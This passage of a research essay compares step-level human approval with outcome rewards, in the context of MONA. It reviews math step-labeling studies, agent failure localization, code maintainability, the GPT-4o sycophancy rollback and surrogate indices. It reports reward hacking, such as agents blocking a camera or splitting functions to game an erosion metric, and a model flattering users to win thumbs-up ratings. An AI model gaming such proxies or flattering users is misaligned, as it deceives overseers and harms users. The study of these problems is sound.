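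None of the runs with learned approval returned to heavy hacking. In the best of these runs, the agent never hacked, behaved as intended in 11.9 percent of attempts, and had an average true reward of −0.363. An agent that wanders until the 50 steps run out gets a reward of −0.5, so most attempts in the best run probably scored close to that.

The fall from 99.9 to 11.9 percent is hard to attribute to imperfect approval alone, because the two figures come from very different amounts of training. The runs with perfect approval lasted about a million steps. Heath's best run lasted 1,536, roughly 650 times fewer, and the longest lasted 3,072. Most of the settings also had only one run each. An agent that has barely begun to learn will fail at the task whatever its approval is like. It will also fail to block the camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath makes the same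 point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behavior, good or bad.

Training with perfect approval for the same 1,536 steps would help to separate these explanations. If that agent also succeeded in only about a tenth of its attempts, the short training would explain the low success rate. If it did much better, the gap would be a first estimate of how much the classifiers' errors lower the success rate. Training with the learned approval for a million steps would then show whether the agent eventually catches up, levels off below the ideal, or learns to exploit the classifiers.

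Training a classifier to predict hacking also requires knowing which sampled attempts were hacks, and a real rater might not know this. A program can identify the hacks in a grid with two boxes, but MONA is meant for cases where nobody can.

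## How well people judge a step before its result is known

The raters in the grid and the worked examples made errors of a chosen size. Measuring a real rater's errors requires knowing the correct rating, which is easiest to determine in mathematics. A written solution divides into lines, its final answer is right or wrong, and an expert can usually point to the line where it first goes wrong.

A rater can judge whether a line of a solution is correct and whether it leads toward the answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), illustrates its rating method with a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If x is the numerator, a good solution reaches 5x = 6x − 14, which gives the answer 14. A rater could tell that the line 5x = 6x − 7 is wrong without reading on. A line stating that x cannot be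 zero would be correct but would bring the answer hardly any closer. Approval, as MONA uses it, depends mostly on the second judgment, while most research on step ratings measures the first.

### Labels from people

For the OpenAI project, people labeled about 800,000 lines in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition math problems. A version of GPT-4 had written the solutions. People marked a line neutral if it was correct and reasonable, positive if it also made progress toward the solution, and negative otherwise. Choosing between neutral and positive required a small prediction about whether the line would help solve the problem.

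In an early phase, raters labeled several candidates for each line, and the solution continued from one they had marked positive or, if there was none, from a neutral one. Solutions often got stuck in long series of neutral lines that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". The team then switched to showing raters complete solutions and ending the rating at the first negative line. About 95 percent of the labels come from this later phase, so the dataset mainly records where solutions first go wrong.

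The only figure for the raters' accuracy is a minimum. Before the later phase, each rater answered 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time. The team kept mixing in test questions afterward and dropped raters whose work got worse. It also gave raters the correct final answer to help them notice their own misunderstandings, an advantage an immediate rater would lack. But the solutions were unusually hard to judge, because the team picked wrong ones that had fooled its best model.

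### Labels from finishing the solution

Paying people to read hundreds of thousands of lines is expensive, and several groups have tried to replace them with a calculation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, had a language model finish a solution several times from a given line and counted how often it reached the known answer. They define two labels:

Soft label = attempts that reach the right answer / all attempts from that line

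Hard label = 1 if at least one attempt reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

The soft label estimates the value of the partial solution up to that line, for the model that finishes it. The label is measured from results rather than forecast, so it is not immediate feedback, and it only works where someone already knows the answer.

Wang and colleagues checked the hard labels against 160 lines that they had labeled by hand. When the model tried four times to finish the solution from each line, 86 percent of the hard labels were right. The lines came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that the model had trained on. When the researchers removed the questions behind these 160 lines from its training data, the labels got noticeably worse. More attempts also made the hard labels less accurate, because a model that tries often enough will sometimes reach the right answer from a wrong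 line.

Suppose the finishing model succeeds from a correct line of a difficult problem only one time in ten. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent, so the hard label will mark almost half of such lines as wrong. If the model also recovers from a wrong line one time in ten, the rule will mark 57 percent of those lines as correct, the same share as for correct lines, so the label can't distinguish the two. In the fraction problem, a model that continues from 5x = 6x − 7 might recheck the multiplication, find 14 and finish correctly. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) attributes part of the error in computed labels to this kind of reflection, which makes a line look better than it is. It also finds that the labels are highly sensitive to which model does the finishing.

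*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, a program that does the calculation with less computing. It tests the middle of a wrong solution first. If any attempt to finish from there reaches the right answer, the program looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise it looks in the first half. It then divides that half in the same way. A solution in sixteen parts needs about four tests instead of sixteen. The program also keeps the finished attempts and searches them for errors. With the same amount of computing, it produced 15 million labels, while the older method produced 200,000.

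### Which labels train the better verifier

Researchers mostly use step labels to train a verifier, or process reward model, which scores every line of a new solution. They commonly test it by having another model write many solutions to each problem, letting the verifier pick one, and counting how often the pick has the right answer.

On this test, computed labels have often beaten human ones. Wang and colleagues found that their verifier, trained on computed labels, did better on MATH than one trained on OpenAI's human labels. They attribute this to having four times as much data, and to the fact that people had labeled solutions by GPT-4 while the test used solutions by smaller open models. Luo and colleagues used each verifier to weight a vote among 64 solutions to each of 500 problems. With solutions by Gemini Pro, a Google model, their computed labels led to 69.4 percent correct answers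 and the human labels to 67.6, a difference of nine problems. With a smaller model, Gemma 2 27B, the scores were 58.2 and 57.2, a difference of five problems. A plain majority vote without any verifier scored 67.2 and 54.7, so the human labels added very little for Gemini Pro. Luo and colleagues say that the effect of errors in their labels remains uncertain.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares verifiers made by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on four sets of labels. Two sets were computed, one came from a larger language model that judged each line, and one was a set of human labels from OpenAI. Each verifier took two tests. In the first, it picked one of eight solutions. In the second, it had to find the first wrong line in a solution, or pass the solution if every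 line was right. The score for the second test is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a verifier can't do well by approving or rejecting everything.

| Source of the labels | Labeled solutions | Picks a right answer from eight (%) | Finds the first error (score out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computed, Wang and colleagues' data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
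| Computed, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

On the first test, the four verifiers scored within two points of each other, and all did worse than a majority vote among the eight solutions, which scored 66.2. On the second, the verifier trained on human labels was clearly the best, despite having the least training data. It also did best on two harder collections of Olympiad-level problems, though people had labeled only MATH problems.

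The tests disagree because a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. The second test uses *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from an overlapping Qwen team, for which experts marked the first error in 3,400 solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the experts found a wrong step in 3.5 percent for grade-school problems, 18.8 percent for MATH problems, and 51.8 percent for problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest collection. A verifier that notices such errors will reject some solutions whose answers are right, which lowers its score on the first test. A verifier trained on computed labels is closer to a predictor of the final answer, so it does better on that test.

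Computed labels, which contain information about outcomes, may work as well as human labels for a developer who only needs answers to problems that have definite ones. A developer who wants a model to judge reasoning when nobody can check the answer should prefer human labels. The second test slightly favors human labels, though, because people also made its answer key, using a similar idea of what an error is.

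The more recent *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also supports this. It tests its own verifiers on ProcessBench and finds that labels inferred without step-by-step annotation give very low scores. The Qwen team's final verifier, which had many additional step labels, scores best overall. Those labels were computed rather than made by people, and the team kept one only where a language model, judging the lines directly, placed the first error in the same spot.

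### How often experts agree

ProcessBench also provides the best evidence of how hard it is to judge a single step. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and required them to pass an examination. The annotators only had to find the first wrong step in a finished solution, but when they didn't know the correct approach, they hesitated and labeled more slowly and less accurately. The team then gave them a reference solution for every problem.

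Even with that help, the experts often disagreed. Three of them labeled each solution. If they differed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth, and it discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed, which happened about 30 percent of the time. Among the flawed solutions the team kept, the first three experts all chose the same line in 67 percent of grade-school cases and 48 percent of Omni-MATH cases. The true rates must be lower, since these figures leave out the discarded solutions. The first three agreed more often on flawless solutions, in 96 percent of grade-school cases and 80 percent of Omni-MATH cases.

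For immediate feedback, the hesitation may matter more than the disagreement. An agent working on a new problem has no reference solution to show its rater. If doctoral-level mathematicians struggle to judge lines without one, even when the problems have known answers and solutions of around nine lines, a person who rates original mathematics step by step will presumably struggle more.

Studies of AI agents allow a rough comparison between judging steps and judging results. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students in AI judged whether computer-using agents had completed their tasks, and a second student independently repeated about a third of the work for three agents. The pairs agreed 89 to 99 percent of the time, with a kappa between 0.77 and 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers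 read failed runs by teams of AI agents to find the step where the failure began. Their agreement on a similar scale was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent responsible. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 on the critical step in customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, but 0.67 on longer runs with more code.

The gap between results and steps is only suggestive support for Ngo's and Leike's belief that results are easier to judge, because the studies used different people, tasks and statistics. All of these annotators read the complete run before choosing a step, and those looking for a failing step knew the run had failed. A rater giving feedback while the agent was still working would know less.

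### Finding the step where an agent failed

People can agree about a step and all be wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked step labels against a measurement. They had an agent based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 150 real programming tasks eight times each. For 47 of the failed runs, they restored the agent's files and conversation to their state after a given step, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. They used an average of 331 continuations per run. The resulting curve shows the agent's chance of success after each step, which is the value of the situation for that agent. A bad step should show up as a drop in the curve.

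Four OpenAI models then read each failed run and named the first mistake, giving 162 labels. At 107 of the labeled steps (66 percent), the agent's chance of success did not fall. Only seven labels (4 percent) were in the interval where the chance dropped most. Another 45 came after that interval, and 43 came so late that the run was already almost certainly lost. The runs averaged about 61 steps, so a step picked at random would match any particular step less than 2 percent of the time. The interval sometimes spans several steps, which makes a random match more likely, so the models did not do much better than guessing.

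One person with a software-engineering background labeled 30 of the failed runs and ten successful ones, without being told which were which. The annotator told them apart well, reporting a mistake in only one of the ten successful runs. But of the 23 mistakes reported in failed runs, two fell within the decisive interval and 18 came after it. The team had measured the chance of success before and after ten of these steps, and at five of them it did not drop. These numbers are small and come from a single person, but they fit the explanation that readers notice an error message or a failed test, and that the bad idea that led to it looked reasonable when the agent adopted it.

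The measurement has limits too. The curve shows the chance of success for this particular agent. If the agent makes the same mistake in most attempts, its chance of success is already low before the mistake and hardly falls afterward. A reader who marks that step has found a real error, but the curve won't show it. Shen and colleagues estimated most values near the labels from 16 continuations. At a success rate around 0.4, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.17, so the method will miss many real drops of 0.1. The results come from only 21 tasks, because the agent nearly always succeeded or failed at the rest.

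Another test avoids some of these problems by measuring whether the labels are useful. If a developer can tell where a run went bad, she can stop it there and restart with the steps she has left. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the point indicated by the curve would raise the success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, and real restarts confirmed an advantage. Restarting where a model had placed the first mistake lowered the success rate by 0.03 to 0.08. The curve takes a lot of work to produce and depends on later results, so an immediate rater could not have it. But the gap between the two results gives an idea of how much a rater loses by judging steps without knowing what they lead to.

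The models and the person answered a question about mistakes, though, while a MONA rater would judge how promising a step is. She might do better if she estimated, after each step, how likely the agent was to finish the task. Shen and colleagues did not test this.

### What help adds

The simplest way to help raters is to give them the correct answer or a reference solution. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI gave their raters the correct answers but deliberately withheld reference solutions, to avoid biasing them toward one path. A rater who compares each line with a reference solution will find errors faster, but may also mark down a correct approach that the reference does not use, which is the worry about Move 37 on a small scale. Zheng and colleagues gave the ProcessBench experts both answers and reference solutions, and tried to prevent this problem by telling them to check every line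 of the solution being judged.

AI judges can also help, and in mathematics they were already strong by the end of 2024. On the ProcessBench test, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 with no special training as a verifier, while the verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels scored 56.5. The benchmark may overstate o1-mini's ability because it leaves out the solutions on which the experts could not agree, which are the cases where a human rater would need help most. On the remaining solutions, a rater with such a model could probably do much better than one without it.

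The results for the programming runs are less encouraging, even though the judges were much newer models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reported mistakes in eight of the ten successful runs. A successful run can contain a mistake that the agent later repaired, but the human annotator found only one mistake. A rater who relied on these models would have marked down a lot of successful work.

Help can also make a rater more confident without making her more accurate. When asked three times to find the step that mattered in each of the same 20 runs, GPT-6 Astra named the same step every time in 19 of them, while the older GPT-5.5 did so in only six. Astra was no better at finding that step, though a person watching both would trust it more for its consistency. At 65 percent of the steps Astra named and 58 percent of those GPT-5.5 named, the agent's chance of success did not drop.

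Agreement among people can be misleading. The three annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* started from draft labels written by a model that knew the details of each failure. The drafts may have helped them find the right step, or may have led them all to the same step simply because they shared a starting point. Without a group that worked unaided, we can't tell which explains the high agreement on τ²-Bench.

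### Errors that raters share

Raters' errors in these studies are partly random and partly due to shared bias. The scatter in the ProcessBench experts' first choices looks partly like noise, and adding a fourth and fifth expert often produced a majority. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that noise alone can make verifiers worse when the number of labels is fixed. Its experiments randomly flip some of OpenAI's human labels, and one common type of verifier, which outputs a score directly, is highly sensitive to the change. A second type, which writes out its reasoning about each step, held up better in mathematics.

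The tendency to blame a step after the damage is done looks more like a bias than random error. Most of the after-the-fact labels that missed the decisive interval were too late, both for the person and for the models. Asking more people to read the same run would probably produce more labels near the first visible failure. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* defines the root-cause step as the first one where the failure becomes visible, so its annotators would be following instructions if they chose a step after the damage.

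AI raters can share errors more completely than people do. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol named the same step in 52 of 57 runs, so using both as judges adds almost nothing to using one. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5 and o3, an older OpenAI model, all named the same step in only three of those runs. A developer who takes a majority vote among several judges should therefore count closely related models as one judge.

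It is better to combine raters that go wrong for different reasons. A label computed by having a model finish the solution from a given step fails when that model is too weak or too good at recovering from errors, and a language model that reads the step fails when the error is subtle. Zhang and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on where the first error was in only about 40 percent of 860,000 solutions. A verifier trained on just those solutions found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels, and much better than one trained on all of the computed labels. This method needs an answer key, so it can't be used for most of the work people want agents to do.

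People can judge a step most reliably before its result is known when its correctness doesn't depend on what happens next. In school mathematics, a rater can judge each line almost by itself, and averaging a few raters removes much of the remaining error. On Olympiad problems, experts with a reference solution still disagree about where the first error is, and machine raters vary widely in accuracy. Flawed solutions in Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level benchmark, average 8.6 lines, so a random guess would find the first error about one time in nine. The verifier trained on the Qwen team's computed labels found it 12 percent of the time, the one trained on human labels 30 percent, and o1-mini 75 percent.

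Steps in long programming runs are the hardest to judge, because a step's quality depends on what the agent will do with it. Two thirds of the models' labels were for runs in which the chance of success fell over several steps, with no single step accounting for half of the loss. A person who rates every command will have trouble seeing such small losses. She might notice them if she rated an hour of work at a time, as Lindner suggests, because they would add up to a larger one.

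## Work whose quality shows only later

In the programming runs that Shen and colleagues studied, a test suite determined success as soon as the agent stopped. But much of what people want from a program becomes clear only later. A change can pass its tests and still make the program harder to modify for years.

| Time until the result | Question | What a rater can see at once | What an outcome reward could use | What is missing |
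| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds | Does the code work? | Whether it looks correct | Unit tests, which run the code and check its output | Behavior that no test covers |
| Days | Will the project accept the change? | Style, scope, likely side effects | The decision of the people who run the project | Enough reviewers for thousands of attempts |
| Months | Does the code stay easy to change? | Its structure, and guesses about later requests | Success on later changes, if a developer can replay them | The requests that will really come |
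| Years | Was the research or strategy right? | Whether the argument is plausible | Reviews or forecasts | The result |

Advice and teaching can be just as slow, since a retirement plan or a year of schooling may take decades to prove itself.

Outcome training can't use a result that arrives after training has ended. In the MONA coding experiment, the agents learned over more than 500 updates, each building on the one before. If each update had to wait three months for a result, 500 updates would take 125 years. A developer can avoid the wait by rewarding something she can measure sooner, but she is then relying on a prediction of the late result, much as a rater does.

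### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests don't fully measure what people want, even when the quality of the work shows within days. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source Python projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by AI agents. The patches addressed real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores patches with automated tests, and most had passed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

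The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 percent of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68 percent. Even after this adjustment, the share of the agents' patches that passed the tests was about 24 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers accepted. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the projects. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

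The maintainers found these faults by reading the patches, so the raters caught something that the outcome measure missed. But their judgments were also noisy, since they rejected a third of the already accepted patches. METR adds that the agents couldn't respond to the reviews, as a human developer would, and that better prompting might remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, so the share may have changed since.

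A maintainer who rejects clumsy code is mostly predicting that it will cause trouble later. Rewarding an agent when its code is accepted would therefore still train it on human approval, given once at the end of the trajectory. METR did not follow the patches any further, so its study can't show whether the rejected ones would have caused trouble.

### Code that someone has to change again

Researchers can study that later trouble without waiting months, because it depends more on how many changes follow than on how much time passes. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 AI models write programs and then extend their own code as the requirements grew. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, and eventually for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes the rules for Python straight into the search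 code will have to redo much of it, unlike one that keeps the language-specific parts separate. Tests of the first version would probably not reveal this difference.

No agent completed any of the 36 problems. The best one passed every test, old and new, at 14.8 percent of the stages. It met the newest requirements at 28.1 percent, so at about one stage in eight it failed only on earlier requirements.

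Orlanski and colleagues also scored the code itself. Their measure of erosion starts from the complexity of each function, roughly the number of separate paths through it:

Weight of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion = weight of the functions with complexity above 10 / weight of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and eight functions with complexity 5 and 25 lines, which weigh 25 each. Its erosion is 0.5, because the first function has half the total weight. Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs, and the agents' code was on average twice as eroded as the code of 473 open-source Python projects.

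A developer could compute this score within seconds and use it as a reward. But an agent could then cut the large function into three pieces at arbitrary points. Each piece would fall below the threshold and erosion would drop to 0, even if the pieces were hard to follow. It is also doubtful that such scores predict trouble.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this by deleting functions from real projects and having an agent write them again. They kept only the new versions that passed the tests for the old behavior. The same agent then tried to solve a further problem, once starting from its own code and once from the human original. It did worse on its own code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, with the largest drop from 45.2 to 32.0 percent. Standard measures of complexity and size generally did not explain why.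 The clearest signs were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. The individual figures are rough, because each agent ran only once per problem and one benchmark had just 16 problems that could be compared across all the models.

In a later study, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced most of the added difficulty of building on agents' code to faults that tests can find. They took sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects and had agents attempt the second and third changes twice, once on the developers' code and once on the agents' own. Over 1,996 such pairs, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code, with a gap of 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When all the tests for earlier changes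 also had to pass, the success rate was 33.6 percent on the developers' code and 19.6 percent on the agents' own.

In 68 percent of the pairs, the agent's code already failed a test for an earlier change when the new task began. Agents finished with every test passing in only 1.9 percent of these cases, compared with 23.7 percent on the same tasks when they started from the developers' code. When the agent's code had passed all earlier tests, agents succeeded about as often starting from it (56.6 percent) as from the developers' code (54.3 percent). Pan's team measured six properties of the earlier code, such as its size and complexity, and none predicted when it would make an agent fail.

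*SWE-CI* (2026) reports that agents broke previously passing tests more and more often as they maintained a project over many rounds, though for 11 of 20 models each break affected a smaller share of the test suite over time.

The two comparisons with human code may disagree less than they seem to. Patel's team traced failures to details that the existing tests presumably did not cover, while Pan's team used newer models and smaller changes, with a median of 17 lines. In both studies, much of the trouble was in the code from the first day, and more thorough tests could have exposed it within seconds. Such tests are often missing. Pan and colleagues had to write tests for 108 of their 300 changes because the developers had added none that could distinguish a correct version from the old code.

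For software, then, outcome training can account for some effects that appear only months later. A developer could train an agent on a sequence of changes from a project's past and reward it for passing all the tests after the last one, so that the first change also gets credit for the result. A person rating the first change would have to guess the later requests. She might see that the search tool would be hard to extend to other languages, but she can't know whether anyone will ask for them. The replayed requests are only a sample, though, and sequences of three changes are short compared with the life of most programs.

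### Counting what gets finished

Benchmarks of this kind do not show whether anyone ends up using the program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity, measured by the number of saved changes, rose by 40 percent with tools that complete code as the developer types, by 140 percent once developers also used agents that work alongside them, and by 180 percent with agents that work alone.

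The gains were smaller closer to a finished product. Eastwood reports in the MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* that developers with AI tools started 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases. More new apps appeared in four large app stores, but downloads and reviews did not rise with them. The researchers did not estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because these agents can't publish software themselves, so the 180 and 30 percent figures may not cover the same tools.

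Demirer and colleagues attribute the lag in releases to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing and testing, rather than to the extra code being poor. They estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a standard production formula with that elasticity and equal weight on both, raising the AI's contribution by 180 percent while people do no more raises output by only about 24 percent. So releases could lag this far behind even if the code were as good as before. Downloads also depend on marketing and on how many apps people want.

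The study did not measure code quality or compare training methods, but it does show that the early counts are poor substitutes for the later ones. A developer who rewarded an agent for saved changes would be rewarding a count that can nearly triple while releases rise by a third and use does not rise.

### Ratings from the first minute

Users can rate a chatbot's reply in seconds, long before they know whether it helped them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

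OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The company trains its chat models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the primary signal that had been limiting flattery. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the harm came from the ratings.

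The checks before release also relied on quick measures. The new version did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of the ones used to decide on a release measured flattery. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

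In this case, the judgment of a few experienced testers was a better forecast than measured results from the first days of use. This is only one case, and OpenAI does not say how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The testers also did not identify the exact problem, since some were more concerned about tone and style.

Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot failed in a similar way, but its customers learned the truth when the television arrived. Someone who quits a job with a chatbot's encouragement may not know for a year whether that was a mistake, and may never connect the outcome with the chatbot. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but a company can train on that only by waiting for it or predicting it.

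### Predicting late results from early ones

Economists have a method for such predictions. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one forecast of a late outcome. They use two sets of data. One comes from an experiment on some new treatment, with early measures but no late outcome. The other comes from past cases for which both are known. In simplified form:

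Surrogate index = average late outcome of past cases with the same early measures

Estimated long-term effect = average index with the treatment − average index without it

Athey and colleagues built an index to predict long-term outcomes from early ones, and tested it on a job-training program for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. Random assignment had put 4,405 people in the program and 1,040 in a comparison group. The program raised the average employment rate by 11.7 percentage points over the first six quarters, but the effect later faded, and the average gain over nine years was 6.4 points. They learned from three other places in California how people's first six quarters related to their nine-year average. They then applied the index to Riverside's first six quarters and estimated a nine-year gain of 6.1 points.

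A reward based on outcomes after six quarters would have overstated the benefit by more than 80 percent, while the index's forecast from six quarters of data was nearly exact. With only one quarter of data, the index estimated a benefit of 1.1 points. The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they already had the nine-year results. They propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results, so that later studies can reuse them.

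The method depends mainly on surrogacy, the assumption that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Two people with the same early measures must have the same prospects, whether or not they received the treatment. The past cases must also be comparable with the new ones.

Suppose a company knows that 60 percent of people who gave its chatbot a thumbs-up in their first week still used it a year later, compared with 40 percent of the others. Half of the current version's users give a thumbs-up, so its index, the predicted share of users who stay for a year, is 50 percent. A new version gets a thumbs-up from 80 percent of users, which raises the index to 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 percent, so the company expects to gain 6 points. But the new version got its extra ratings through flattery, and people tire of it. Only 50 percent of those who gave a thumbs-up stay,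 and 35 percent of the others. Actual retention is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 35 = 47 percent, 3 points lower than before.

Surrogacy fails here because people who gave the same rating can expect different later outcomes depending on the version they used. Athey and colleagues describe the same danger in advertising, where clicks may predict purchases when advertisements are informative but mislead when a new one is clickbait. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, should reduce the error. They compare this to using several exams so that teaching to one test helps less.

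Nobody can detect the failure from the two data sets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. A hidden common cause can produce a similar error. People with a lot of free time may use a service heavily now and stay with it longer, so the index overstates how much heavy use itself makes people stay. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an index ignoring such causes overestimates long-term effects, and that a change may then raise early engagement while driving people away in the long run.

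### Early measures on online platforms

Companies that run recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees, routinely predict long-term effects from early data. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The platforms' standard problem is to predict from a week of clicks and visits how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users six months later. Sigerson and colleagues note that chatbots may raise a similar problem when a company changes the model.

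The experts agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months 95 percent of the time. Two months is still early, but for most changes the simple short-term measure was hard to improve on.

The exceptions tend to involve the quality of what people see. Facebook stopped using signals against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed the comparison group's. Chatbot flattery looks like this type of exception. The experts thought published work overstates how common reversals are, because reversals make interesting papers, but they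 also said systematic evidence is scarce.

At Netflix, engineers proposed each change and the early measure only helped to judge it. Training optimizes a measure much harder, because it tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever raises the score. One expert gave the example of a platform where visits on day 7 predict visits on day 60. If the platform then sends everyone a notification every seven days, visits on day 7 will rise but will no longer predict visits on day 60. The 95 percent agreement therefore probably overstates how well an early measure would work as a training reward.

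*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) comes closer to training on a predicted late result. It used a surrogate index for 18-month revenue to learn a rule for choosing which customers to target. A rule learned from revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice, while the rule learned from the index did better. Sigerson and colleagues cite a comparison in which a rule learned from an index did about as well as one learned from the true late outcome, but the comparison had little power to detect a difference. Such rules choose among a few fixed actions, whereas a language model can write almost anything and so has far more ways to raise an index without improving the late result.

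The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, even if a platform can run only a few. A developer who trains on predicted satisfaction would likewise have to follow some users for a year to check whether the predictions still hold.

### When the result takes years

Long experiments help little in judging a research direction or a company's strategy. A laboratory usually pursues one direction and never learns what the others would have led to, and past projects differ too much to build a reliable index from them. A reward for research has to come from something available sooner, such as a successful experiment or a panel's forecast of how important the work will be.

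If a panel scores the finished paper, outcome training reinforces whatever impresses the panel, from the choice of question to the wording. The panel knows whether the experiments worked, which a person rating the plan could not know, but it knows hardly more than that person about whether the question will matter in ten years.

Ngo's argument that results are easier to judge than steps depends on having a result to look at. It is much weaker for choosing a research question than for fixing a program or running an experiment, so an agent trained on immediate feedback should lose less capability at choosing questions. That would also fit Ngo's exemption for agents that propose scientific theories. But both kinds of feedback on a research question are forecasts, and both may be poor. An agent trained on either could become very good at proposing research that experts find promising today without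 getting better at picking directions that turn out to be right.

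## Experiments that compare step ratings with outcome rewards

When results arrive within seconds or minutes, researchers can train one copy of a model on step ratings and another on outcomes, then compare them. The MONA coding experiment did this with a flawed outcome measure. Most of the studies below had a reliable one, such as a game score or a known answer, so any performance lost by training on step ratings should be visible. But an experiment can change what the rater knows, who the rater is, or how far training carries credit across steps, and few of these studies change only one.

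### Training by key press

Brad Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin developed TAMER, one of the myopic methods that Leike and colleagues discuss. A person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval of what it has just done. A simple model learns to predict these signals, and the agent takes the action it expects the person to approve of most. It ignores all later feedback when choosing, because Knox and Stone assume that the person has already taken long-term effects into account.

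Knox and Stone (2008) tested step ratings on Tetris in *TAMER*. Nine people, four of them with no background in computer science, trained agents that chose where each falling piece should land. The table compares the agents' average result with the results of other researchers' programs that learned from the game itself.

| Method | Lines per game by the third game | Best lines per game | Games needed to reach the best |
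| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The best program cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the agents that people trained, but it needed a thousand times as many games. This looks like the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the agent further.

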